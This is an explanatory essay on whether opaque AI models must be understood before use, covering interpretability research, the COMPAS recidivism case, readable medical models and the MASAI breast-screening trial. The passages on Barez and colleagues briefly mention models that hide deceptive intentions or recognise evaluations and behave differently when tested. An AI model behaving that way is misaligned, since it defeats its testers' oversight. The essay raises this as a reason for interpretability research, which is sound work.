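# Must opaque AI models be understood before society can benefit from them?

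## The claim that AI must be understood first, and the case against it

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is opaque if people cannot follow how it gets from input to output. The large language models behind chatbots are opaque, as are most programs that recognise images or speech. Engineers, lawyers and philosophers disagree about whether people must understand such systems before society can benefit from them. According to the precondition claim, they must. According to the reliability view, people may use a system that nobody understands if someone has shown that it works well enough. A hospital that accepts the precondition claim will wait for an explanation of its X-ray software instead of running a trial, as it would under the reliability view.

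### Why the makers cannot follow their own network

A neural network is a program that turns numbers into other numbers. It consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by stored weights, adds up the products and passes on a result. The designers choose a training procedure and supply examples, and the procedure, rather than a person, sets the weights by adjusting them little by little to improve the outputs. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of such networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that the designers therefore decide how a model learns but not what it learns.

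A model's makers can print every weight and record the activations, which are the numbers the network computes internally while it processes an input. These numbers are of little use to them, partly because there are so many. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a released language model with 31,749,975,232 parameters, nearly all of them weights. The model uses about 3.3 billion parameters for each token (a word or piece of a word). A reader who spent one second on each active parameter would need about 105 years for a single token. An answer of ordinary length has hundreds of tokens, and the largest models are many times bigger.

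Patience would not be enough either, because the individual entries have no readable meaning. If a neuron became active only when a text mentioned the word "blue", and pushed the output towards blue things when researchers turned it up, they could label it. Researchers more often find what Barez and colleagues call polysemantic neurons, which respond strongly to several concepts that a human would see as unrelated. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that covers both competitive sports and strategic competition. It may become active when the model reads about the Prisoner's Dilemma, a standard puzzle about cooperation, whatever the moral content of the passage. The usual explanation is that a network packs more concepts into a layer than the layer has neurons.

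Researchers have had some success in unpacking them. The same paper describes how one team split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, patterns of activity that each have a single readable meaning. Another team later extracted roughly 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model that the company Anthropic released in 2024. A list of features does not yet amount to an explanation. Barez and colleagues warn that a feature can have a sensible label without the model using it as the label suggests, and that some of what a network represents may have no human name.

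### Opaque to whom, and why

Much of the literature starts from a definition that the philosopher Paul Humphreys developed with computer simulations in mind. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009), he calls a process epistemically opaque to a person X at a time t if and only if X does not know, at t, every "epistemically relevant" element of it. The process is essentially opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X ever to know them all. Opacity in this sense depends on the person as well as the process, so the same process can be opaque to a patient and clear to an engineer. Which elements count as relevant is also partly a matter of judgement, since one mathematician will skip a step in a proof that another needs to see. Humphreys holds that most computer simulations are essentially opaque to humans, and have been since scientists began to automate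 their calculations in the 1940s.

A system can be complex without being opaque, as an airliner is. Investigators can often trace a crash to a part, because engineers gave each part a function. Greif's *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* sets Humphreys's later definition beside an earlier one, under which a process is transparent to someone who can break it down into steps that are acceptable individually and in combination. Every step in a neural network is plain arithmetic, which should help it meet this standard, but Greif argues that the elementary steps of a computer model do not individually stand for anything in the world. A person has to interpret the structure as a whole, which is harder in a larger model, though size is not the only cause of the difficulty.

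Opacity can also have causes outside the model itself. Jenna Burrell's *How the machine thinks* (2016) distinguishes opacity that comes from corporate or state secrecy, from technical illiteracy, and from machine-learning algorithms themselves and the scale at which people use them. Disclosure can remove opacity caused by secrecy. In *Deep opacity in AI*, Müller (2025) gives the example of a bank that tells an applicant only that "the system has decided", although the bank could find out the reasons if it wished. He calls this shallow opacity. When the cause is a lack of technical skill, people can be taught, or an expert can interpret the system for them.

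Neither remedy addresses the remaining kind of opacity. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026) concludes that users of an open language model, unlike users of ordinary open software, must still trust the developer, and that publishing the weights helps attackers. Wood and Rebera (2026) observe in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* that even an expert with full access may run out of time, because developers retrain some systems within weeks or months and a finished review may describe a version that is no longer running. Müller uses the term "deep opacity" only for cases in which the experts could not know what the system might do, however hard they tried.

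Transparency, the opposite of opacity, can belong to a model, an organisation or a decision. A company can be transparent about an opaque model, for example by publishing everything about how it tests the model. A system is explainable if people can be given reasons for its outputs that they can understand. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained model, and also the degree to which people can understand it. These properties do not always occur together. Esposito (2023), in *Does Explainability Require Transparency?*, draws on the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's theory of communication to argue that a machine can be explainable without being transparent.

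Explaining a decision is also different from explaining a model. Müller notes that when someone asks why a bank refused them a credit card, they are asking for a justification and not merely a cause. "Your income is below our limit for this card" answers the question, and nobody needs to trace the network's computation to say it. A complete account of the network's arithmetic would not answer it, since the applicant would still not know whether the refusal was right or what to do next. The danger is that an organisation can offer a pleasant reason that had nothing to do with the output. Such a reason lacks faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reports what the model in fact relied on, and outsiders may find this hard to detect.

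### The precondition claim as an argument

Written out, the precondition claim rests on four premises, and a reader may accept some and reject others:

- Without an explanation, nobody has good grounds for trusting what a system puts out.
- Without an explanation, nobody can put a limit on the system's errors in cases unlike the ones its makers tested.
- People whom a system judges do not receive fair treatment unless someone can tell them why it judged them as it did.
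- Lawmakers and courts will not permit, and the public will not willingly use, systems that nobody can explain.

According to each premise, a social benefit depends on something that only an explanation of the model can provide. The argument therefore fails wherever something else can provide it, and most of the dispute is about whether anything else can.

*What explainable AI is*, an article on the AI policy site of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), supports the premise about trust. It says that "trust is built on understanding" and that users who grasp a system's logic are more likely to follow its recommendations. But this describes how people feel, while the premise is about whether they have grounds for trust, and a user can follow a well-explained recommendation that is wrong. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) lists the idea that transparency is a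 prerequisite for trust among five assumptions of explainability research that do not hold up against the evidence. Bigdeli et al. (2025), in *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations*, add that explanations can mislead, even making a biased system look fair, and that a tool needs no justification of its own so long as its use is justified. The premise does seem too strong, since a long record of correct outputs is also a ground for trust. Whether such a record is enough relates to a long-standing disagreement, mentioned by Humphreys, over whether the user of a scientific instrument must know what goes on inside it.

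The premise about errors has more support. Tests cover a finite set of inputs, and Barez and colleagues stress that two models can give identical answers on all of them even though one uses a method that will carry over to new cases and the other uses a shortcut that will not. Tests can confirm that a model has a capability, but not that it lacks one. Wood and Rebera describe what this means for users. If security staff use a program to flag threats in video and it flags an unarmed person, someone reviews the footage and no harm is done. But if the same program steers a weapon that selects its own targets, nobody can keep it out of dangerous situations beforehand, because nobody knows which situations are dangerous. Opacity also makes failures harder to investigate. Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, contrasts language models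 with aircraft, which carry flight recorders so that investigators can find the cause of a crash and prevent the next one.

This establishes a gap in testing, but not that explanations can fill it. Barez and colleagues, who are specialists in the field, are careful on this point. They imagine a team that searches 30% of a model's computations, finds no mechanism for deception, and reports that there is none, though the mechanism may be in the other 70%. They also call the common assumption that understanding a model makes it safer "largely untested".

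Tshilidzi Marwala (2026) states the fairness premise in the United Nations University's *Rational Opacity*. His examples are people whom an AI system has turned down for credit, state benefits or early release from prison. He argues that they cannot meaningfully appeal if nobody can tell them the grounds, even when the system has worked as its designers intended. Marwala concedes that human institutions have always been opaque too, but replies that a person can question a flawed human judgement, appeal against it and with persistence overturn it, whereas an algorithm handles millions of cases a day, too many for the usual means of redress. Readers of Schliesser's essay had a similar exchange. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran compared reliance on language models to reliance on human experts, and D. S. Battistoli answered that a ruler can send an auditor to find out why a bureaucracy acted as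 it did, while no known auditor can retrace the output of a language model.

Marwala's remedies are narrower than his diagnosis. He asks for audits that regulators are equipped to carry out, explanations for the people affected, and clarity about who is responsible when a system errs. These demands concern organisations and decisions, and they amount to accountability and contestability. Accountability means that someone must answer for a decision and put right its harms, and contestability means that the person affected can challenge the decision and have it corrected. An agency could in principle provide both for a model it cannot interpret, if it can check the facts of a case afresh and is willing to reverse itself. Müller raises a concern about double standards without settling it, noting that people are not very good at explaining their own decisions and that the law requires much more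 of them in a courtroom than elsewhere.

The premise about uptake is partly a prediction, so events can confirm or refute it. Wood and Rebera argue that opacity can make it negligent to use a system when the user could have foreseen that it might behave dangerously, but not exactly how. They also argue that opacity can make a system lose its users' confidence and society's acceptance, which reduces the good that even a good system does. The legal half of the premise depends on particular statutes, whose requirements differ between lending, medicine and road traffic.

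### The reliability view

Defenders of the reliability view reply that people have never had to understand things before using them. Drivers do not study engines, as an article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review notes, and someone whose phone corrects a typing error wants the right word, not the algorithm. The international standards that *Update Opacity* (2026) cites define reliability as the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. A maker can demonstrate this through trials before release and monitoring afterwards. Checks on each output can catch many of the remaining errors, and the law can hold someone liable for the rest. The philosopher Alex John London defends such a policy for medicine, where doctors prescribe some drugs that work for unknown reasons, and computational reliabilism builds a theory of knowledge on the same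 idea. Barez and colleagues report the argument that requiring complete understanding before release would delay both useful applications and the experience from which safety researchers learn.

The comparison with cars is weaker than it looks, because drivers who don't understand their cars can rely on mechanics who do, and there may be nobody who understands a neural network that well. The words "under given conditions" also limit the argument, since a demonstration shows reliability only under the conditions tested, and the premise about errors concerns all the others. *Update Opacity* adds that trustworthiness in European policy includes accountability, privacy and human oversight as well as correct performance. A welfare program could be highly reliable and still leave a wrongly refused claimant with nobody to turn to.

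### Opacity as something to govern

A middle position is that institutions should manage opacity rather than abolish or ignore it. Herrera and Calderón (2025) develop this proposal in the most detail in *Opacity as a Feature, Not a Flaw*, with a three-stage framework called LoBOX ("Lack of Belief: Opacity & eXplainability"). They distinguish accidental opacity, which has avoidable causes such as bad documentation, confusing interfaces and institutional secrecy, from per se opacity, which is inherent in complex models and persists even for experts.

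1. Reduce accidental opacity while designing the system. In their illustration, a welfare agency sends out automated rejections without reasons. After an audit it gives specific grounds, cites the rules and opens a route of appeal, and the algorithm stays as complex as it was.
2. Bound the opacity that remains. Experts estimate which inputs drove an output, and the organisation writes down the conditions under which anyone may use the system. Their example is a model that looks for abnormalities in chest X-rays, whose developers cannot interpret its inner logic. The hospital restricts what the model may do on its own, records each diagnostic decision and lets patients consult a human expert.
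3. Delegate trust to institutions, through outside audits, attempts to break the system, human oversight and means of redress.

A feedback loop connects the stages. If someone discovers new biases in a system that an organisation thought it had bounded, the system goes back to stage two. If people cannot understand or challenge the system's decisions, it goes back to stage one.

Herrera and Calderón liken stage three to vaccination, since citizens trust public health authorities without knowing the biochemistry of vaccines. The analogy supports their case less than they suggest. Citizens can rely on those authorities because specialists have tested the vaccines in large trials and know a good deal about how they work. Audit boards for an opaque model need evidence of their own, and the framework does not specify how much is enough. Its examples are also illustrations rather than documented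 cases. The framework's most useful contribution is the order in which it puts the work, because much of what people resent in automated decisions is accidental opacity, which an agency can remove without any advance in the science of neural networks. Wood and Rebera rely instead on the individual user. They argue that people of good character and trained judgement can responsibly use systems they do not fully understand, provided they have at least minimal sufficient knowledge of how the system functions.

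### Three readings of "must be resolved"

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "must". The claim that AI must be understood first is hard to defend as a rule for every use of AI, because a single opaque system with a clear benefit and tolerable errors is enough to refute it. Such a rule would exclude autocorrect on phones and, by Humphreys' account, most computer simulation in science.

A more modest reading applies the rule only to some uses. The Stanford Social Innovation Review article calls explainability crucial in certain cases, including health care, and Barez and colleagues would generally let developers release systems that meet well-defined practical thresholds, with exceptions for high-stakes domains. It is hard to say which uses the rule should cover and why. High stakes alone may not be the right criterion, because delay also does the most harm where stakes are high.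 What the person affected is owed, and whether anyone can check the output independently, may matter more.

On the narrowest reading, the rule applies only to models more capable than today's. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has made a case of this kind, which rests almost entirely on the premise about errors. Barez and colleagues hold that inspecting a model's internals is most necessary for detecting intentions that its outputs do not show, for verifying that it lacks a capability, and for guarantees that must hold beyond the tested inputs. They add that a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave accordingly (evaluation awareness), and that a tester who sees only outputs may never find out. They leave open whether inspection will remain necessary, since better training methods might remove the failures that now call for it. They report that safety researchers do not agree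 on this.

Nine cases provide evidence for choosing between these readings. They range from models simple enough to read, through breast screening, credit scoring and driverless cars, to machine-checked proofs and the most capable language models. The same four questions apply to each case. What benefit did people seek, and did they get it? Was it the model, the organisation or the decision that was opaque? What was used in place of an explanation? What went wrong, and would an explanation have caught it?

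## A pneumonia model and a recidivism score: using models that people can read

One way to avoid opacity is to use an interpretable-by-design model, which is simple or structured enough for a person to read how it reaches its output. Where such a model performs as well as an opaque one, people don't have to choose between understanding a model and benefiting from it. A hospital model and a criminal-justice score suggest that this happens more often than many developers assume. But both work on tables of facts about people, and the evidence from language models is less encouraging.

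### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, a project at several institutions tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. The aim was to save money without harming patients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues report in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) that the most accurate models were neural networks. The researchers measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient who died a higher risk than a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. On one set of records, the neural network scored 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard method that adds up weighted factors.

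The team nevertheless decided not to use the neural network on patients, because of a rule in a different model, one made up of if-then rules. The rule predicted that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die. This pattern was real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment lowered their death rate below that of other patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied asthmatic patients the care that had lowered their death rate.

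An accuracy test would not have exposed the problem, because the test records came from the same source as the training records and the asthma rule would have improved a model's score. A clinical trial might have exposed it, but only after doctors had sent asthmatic patients home. The researchers caught it before the model was used on patients because they could see the rule and knew enough medicine to disbelieve it.

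The team also knew how to remove the asthma effect from the neural network, for instance by retraining it without asthmatic patients. But they worried that it might have learned other patterns of the same kind. Caruana and colleagues give the example of pregnant women with pneumonia. If these women also received aggressive treatment, the network might have recommended sending them home too. The team chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could correct this by changing a single weight. However, a less accurate model misjudges more patients, and nobody measured whether the caution saved lives on balance.

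Two decades later Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets with a generalised additive model with pairwise terms, or GA2M. It gives each patient a risk score:

score = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

β₀ is a baseline. Each fⱼ is a curve that turns one fact about the patient, such as age or temperature, into points for or against survival, and each fᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of facts. The training procedure fits the single curves first. It then ranks the possible pairs by how well they account for the remaining errors, and keeps the best few. A person can look at every curve as a graph and at every pair as a coloured map.

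The score is the logarithm of the odds of death, and the formula 1/(1 + e^−score) turns it into a probability. A score of −2.2 means a risk of about 10%, roughly the average in these records. A fever above 41.5°C adds about one point, which raises the risk to 23%. If the asthma graph subtracted half a point (an invented figure), an otherwise average patient with asthma would appear to have a risk of only 6%.

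The dataset recorded 46 facts about each of 14,199 patients, 10.86% of whom died. The finished model had 56 terms, ten of them for pairs of facts. One of its graphs again showed asthma lowering the risk. An expert can set that graph to zero or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk, without changing the others. Other graphs showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the risk, probably because these patients too received earlier and more aggressive care. The rules of the 1990s had not contained these patterns. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a later account of the work, the researchers say they believe the old neural network had learned the chest pain pattern without anyone knowing, which would mean the decision to shelve it was sound.

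The readable model did not lose accuracy. Caruana and colleagues compared it with simpler methods and two opaque methods that combine many decision trees. They repeated the comparison on a second task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, using the records of nearly 300,000 patients.

| Model | Readable? | AUC, pneumonia deaths | AUC, readmission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.843 | 0.752 |
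| Additive model without pairs | Yes | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| GA2M | Yes | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forests | No | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| LogitBoost | No | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The comparison does not include a neural network, but the 1990s network had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on the same pneumonia records, which would put it roughly level with the GA2M.

People can read a model and still not know what its patterns mean or whether to change them. The pneumonia model shows jumps in risk at ages 67 and 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement may explain the first, but they cannot rule out chance or some other factor. The readmission model has more than 4,000 terms, too many to inspect carefully, so they show only the terms that matter most for a given patient. Whether a pattern needs repair also depends on what the model is for. In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*,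 Caruana (2022) considers the unedited pneumonia model good for health insurers, who want to predict what will happen under existing care. A doctor deciding on that care needs the edited version.

### A secret score in a Wisconsin court

The recidivism score, COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), estimates whether a person will offend again. Its developer, Northpointe (now Equivant), treats the formula as a trade secret. The main version uses 137 questions, which officials put to defendants after arrest, as *Understanding risk with FOTRES?* explains. One is whether the defendant's parents were ever in prison. The software returns scores from 1 to 10, and 8 or more counts as high. By 2018 COMPAS had assessed over a million offenders, according to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018).

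Prosecutors in Wisconsin accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. Loomis denied this but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included COMPAS scores, which were high on all three scales. It also included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone should go to prison. The judge mentioned the scores among the reasons for refusing probation and imposed terms of four and seven years, a total of eleven, with six in confinement. Loomis appealed, partly because he could not challenge the accuracy of a score when nobody would tell him how the company had calculated it.

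In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin upheld the sentence. The court pointed out that Loomis had seen the same report as the judge. It listed 21 questions with his answers, such as the number of his earlier arrests, and he could have corrected them or argued that other evidence outweighed the scores. The trial judge had also said that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS. But the court set limits. A score may not be the determining factor in a decision about whether an offender can live safely in the community, and any report containing one must warn the judge of four things:

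- The company has kept secret how it weighs the factors.
- Nobody has yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether it rates too many minority offenders as high risk.
- Its users must keep checking and adjusting it as populations change.

These warnings, the judge's own stated reasons, and the right to check the answers took the place of an explanation. These safeguards protect a defendant better against wrong inputs than against wrong weights. Loomis could have disputed a count of his arrests, but he could not show how much that count mattered. Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the outcome but wrote that "this court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem". The judges had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how COMPAS worked and received few answers, and the court had turned down Northpointe's offer of a written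 brief.

This was what Müller calls shallow opacity. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, notes that experts designed COMPAS by hand and that, judging by its documentation, people could read it if the company published it. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives examples of what publication would help reveal. COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime, which many judges may not know. Typing errors are also common. If clerks enter 130 answers per form and get 1% wrong, about 73% of forms (1 − 0.99¹³⁰) will contain at least one mistake.

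Secrecy also made a dispute about race hard to settle. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica analysed scores from Broward County, Florida, and found that black defendants were far more likely than white ones to receive a wrongly high rating. Northpointe disputed the analysis. ProPublica had also inferred from a simple linear model of the scores that COMPAS depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin objects that COMPAS does not seem to be linear, so the inference may be wrong. Publishing the formula would have resolved that disagreement. Anyone can check the finding about unequal errors without the formula, by comparing scores with later arrests.

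### Two facts, three rules

The case for such a score is that it should help courts reduce reoffending and keep low-risk people out of prison. It can do that only if it predicts well, and the evidence before the Wisconsin court was mixed. A 2007 review for California's prison service found no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending among its inmates. A 2010 study for the same service found the tool reliable, though its scale for violent offences fell short of the usual standard.

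Julia Dressel and Hany Farid of Dartmouth College then asked whether a short questionnaire could do as well as the long one. Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?* reports that COMPAS classified 65.4% of defendants correctly, while a logistic regression that used seven facts about each person classified 66.6% correctly. A second regression, which used only age and the number of previous convictions, did about as well as COMPAS.

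They also asked 400 untrained people online to each read 50 short descriptions of real defendants and guess who would offend again within two years. The participants were right 62% of the time. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) obtained nearly the same result under similar conditions in *The Limits of Human Predictions of Recidivism*, but algorithms beat people on three other datasets. So the original study is better evidence for replacing COMPAS with a simple formula than for replacing formulas with intuition.

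A still more readable alternative came from a program called CORELS (Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists), which Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017) describe in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*. Given the Florida records that ProPublica had used, it produced this complete model:

1. If the person is 18 to 20 years old and male, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
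3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

CORELS scores each list of rules by adding the share of training cases it gets wrong to a penalty, λ, for every rule it contains, and looks for the list with the lowest score. With λ = 0.01, an extra rule is worth adding only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. Checking every possible list would take far too long, so the program builds lists step by step and calculates the lowest score that each unfinished list could still lead to. If a finished list already has a lower score, the program drops the unfinished one and every list that would extend it. When no unfinished lists remain, the program has proved that no other list of the permitted kind scores lower on the training data than the best one it found.

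Suppose a court applies the list to Mark, an invented defendant who is 22 and has two prior offences. He is too old for the first rule but matches the second, so the model predicts an arrest and ignores the later rules. Mark can see exactly what counted against him. If one of the two offences belongs to someone else, correcting the record changes the prediction. Waiting until he turns 24 would also change it, which may strike him and the judge as arbitrary. Both can also see that the model predicts an arrest for every man aged 18 to 20, even one with no record, but not for a woman of the same age and record. Loomis had objected to the use of gender in COMPAS but could not find out how it affected the score.

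In tests, Angelino and colleagues found that the list was right in 66.5% of cases, against 66.0% for COMPAS. The gaps in error rates between black and white defendants were also similar. Readability therefore did not make the predictions fairer, although it lets people see which facts produce the gap. Angelino and colleagues add that their models are unsuitable for making policy, because they do not show causes or account for how serious each kind of mistake is.

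### Rudin's case against explaining opaque models

Many developers prefer to keep an opaque model and add a post-hoc explanation, an account of its output that a separate method produces afterwards. Rudin argues that this is the wrong approach to high-stakes decisions:

1. An explanation that matched the model in every case would be equivalent to it. Its owner could use the explanation and throw the model away.
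2. Any other explanation is wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong in one case out of ten, and a user cannot tell which. Such a user can trust neither the explanation nor the model.
3. Even an explanation that predicts the outputs well may rely on different facts. A model that uses age and criminal record could receive an explanation in terms of race, because the three are correlated.
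4. Many different models often fit the same data about equally well. A large and varied collection of them, which Rudin calls a Rashomon set, probably includes a simple one.
5. Where a readable model performs as well, nobody should use an opaque one.

The argument is strong against giving a defendant a rough summary as the reason for a decision, but weaker against trusting the opaque model itself. An unreliable explanation removes one ground for trusting a model, but supporters of the reliability view never relied on that ground, and will point to the model's test results instead. Imperfect explanations can also help people find faults. Rudin cites a neural network for chest X-rays that had learned to respond to the word "portable" printed on the images, and says that even a post-hoc explanation would have revealed this.

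Rudin presents the step about many models as a conjecture about data. Recidivism suits it well, since the records omit much of what leads to a new arrest and many models reach the same modest accuracy. Even where a simple model exists, finding it can be computationally hard and take expert time. Rudin replies that the harm from flawed decisions outweighs this effort, and that readable models sometimes become more accurate because people can find mistakes in the data. When her team predicted failures in New York's electricity grid, the choice of algorithm made a difference of at most 1%, and the larger gains came from interpreting the results and cleaning up the records.

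Rudin proposes a legal rule that would forbid an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable one exists. A weaker version would make organisations report how well readable methods perform on the same task. Neither rule would require a readable model where it was less accurate, so a hospital could still use an opaque model that was clearly better than any readable one. Both are therefore much weaker than the claim that opaque models must be understood before society can benefit from them.

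### How much accuracy readability costs

INSEAD Knowledge's *Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?* reports that a readable model could replace an opaque one without loss of accuracy on almost 70% of nearly 100 datasets, from fields such as medical diagnosis, pricing and bankruptcy prediction. The underlying study does not support this. The best opaque model was more accurate than the best readable one on 62 of its 90 datasets, or 69%. The difference was small on most datasets and very large on a few, and on some the readable model was clearly more accurate.

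The study counted trees, rule sets and linear formulas as readable only if they had at most seven elements, on the theory that people can hold only about that many in mind. The GA2M for pneumonia, with its 56 terms, would not have met this strict standard. The researchers also counted larger trees and rule sets as opaque, and they chose the best model in each group by its score on the test data, which slightly favours the group with more candidates. For both reasons, the study may overstate how much performance is lost by requiring models to be readable in the looser sense that Caruana and Rudin have in mind.

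Its other results help to predict when choosing a readable model will sacrifice a lot of accuracy. Opaque models had the largest advantage where no simple boundary separated the two outcomes, and the smallest where the data contained a lot of irrelevant information. On the datasets where opaque models did better, small readable models improved when they were trained on the opaque model's predictions instead of the original outcomes, perhaps because the opaque model had filtered out some of the noise. An organisation can then use the readable model alone, without needing to check whether it faithfully explains the opaque one.

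All of these results come from tabular data, in which each column already has a meaning, such as age or number of arrests. A pixel or a fragment of a word means little by itself. INSEAD Knowledge accepts that an opaque model may be the only feasible option for tasks such as face recognition, image-based diagnosis and text generation. Rudin is more hopeful about images. Her group built a network that identifies a bird by comparing parts of the picture, such as the head or throat, with typical parts from training photographs. It was about as accurate as the opaque networks they derived it from. A person can see which parts the network matched, but the network learned how to measure similarity from data.

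### Language models with most connections removed

In November 2025, researchers at OpenAI applied readability by design to language models, work the company introduced in *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025). For *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), they trained small transformers, the type of network behind chatbots, while forcing all but about one in a thousand weights to be zero, so each neuron could influence only a few others.

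The researchers tested the models on simple tasks, such as closing a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it. For each task, they fixed parts of the network at their average values and looked for the smallest circuit that could still do the task. The circuit for quotation marks had twelve units and nine connections. One unit responds to any quotation mark, another distinguishes single marks from double ones, and others carry this information to where the closing mark belongs. These circuits were about a sixteenth the size of those in comparable ordinary models, and a person can trace them from beginning to end.

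*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* reports that a model with fewer nonzero weights is easier to interpret but less capable. Larger models offer a better balance between the two, but the researchers have not been able to keep them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and ordinary language models have billions. In a summary, the researchers call the work "a very ambitious bet" and see a long path to understanding the most powerful models. When leogao (2025), one of the researchers, posted the results on the AI Alignment Forum, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method would scale to larger circuits, since a model's high-level goals presumably involve far more than a couple of neurons. The team has some preliminary evidence that sparse models can help explain existing ordinary ones, which companies such as Anthropic have tried to read directly.

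A follow-up, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* (2026), looks beyond single tasks, because the same component may do something else on other text. For a single weight, the researchers find the passages, across the whole range of training text, where removing it changes the model's predictions. Another language model writes a short description of those passages, and the researchers check the description against text that model did not see. This is a stricter test of understanding than a plausible label, because a wrong description will fail on new text. But knowing when a weight matters only partly explains what it does in combination with millions of others, and the method still requires training a sparse model first.

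## Breast-cancer screening: a clinical trial in place of an explanation

The programs that now look for cancer in mammograms, which are X-ray images of the breast, are neural networks too large for anyone to follow. A hospital cannot replace such a program with a four-line list of rules, as a court could with COMPAS, but it can measure what happens to women when radiologists use the program. Swedish researchers did this in MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a randomised trial of more than 100,000 women. The trial provides some of the strongest evidence that patients can benefit from a model nobody has explained.

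### One reader or two

European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram, and many countries do not have enough radiologists. The MASAI team wanted to know whether software could pick out the scans that need a second reader. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, describe the procedure. Between April 2021 and December 2022, women came for routine screening at four sites in southwest Sweden. After each scan, a computer assigned the images at random to one of two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read them without AI. In the other group, a commercial program called Transpara first gave the scan a risk score from 1 to 10:

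- If the score was 1 to 7, one radiologist read the scan.
- If it was 8 or 9, one radiologist read it, and the program also marked suspicious areas on the image.
- If it was 10, two radiologists read it, again with marks. The program put an extra flag on the riskiest 1% of scans, and the researchers told the readers to recall these women for more tests unless the finding was obviously false.

The readers could see the overall score from the start, but turned on the marks only after they had read the images themselves. Only radiologists could decide to recall a woman, and they could refer a difficult case to a meeting where two of them decided together. The same sixteen radiologists read scans from both groups, and rolled a die before each session to decide which group's scans to read.

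Hernström and colleagues show one scan that the program gave a score of 10. The program circled a small mass with spiky edges and scored that spot 84 out of 98. The woman had an invasive cancer 5 millimetres across. A radiologist could point to the spiky edges as a reason for concern, but the program gave only a circle and a number, and nobody could say how it had arrived at either. It drew no circle on scans with low scores, even though those scores were the reason a second radiologist did not read them.

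The model was therefore opaque both because it was complex and because the manufacturer does not share its code. The researchers were much more transparent about how they organised the trial, publishing their protocol, cut-off scores and plan for analysing the results.

### More cancers found with less reading

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) completed the results by adding the cancers that appeared after screening.

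| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found by screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled for tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, an increase of 29%. The radiologists did 44% less reading, and the number of healthy women they recalled hardly changed. An earlier analysis of the first 80,033 women, which *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises, had found a smaller difference that could have been due to chance. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists may have become better at working with the program as the trial went on.

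Finding more cancers does not always help patients, because some tumours grow too slowly ever to cause harm. Of the 76 additional cancers, 53 were invasive, and most of these were small and had not spread to the lymph nodes. The other 23 were in situ, meaning they had not broken out of the tissue where they began. The number of low-grade in situ cancers, the kind most likely to be harmless, did not rise.

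The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between two screenings, or within two years of a woman's last one. Some are tumours that the readers missed, and others grew quickly after a clear scan. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to count AI as no worse if the top of this range stayed below 1.20, which it narrowly did. The range includes both a fall of about a third and a rise of almost a fifth, so the trial has not shown that AI prevents interval cancers.

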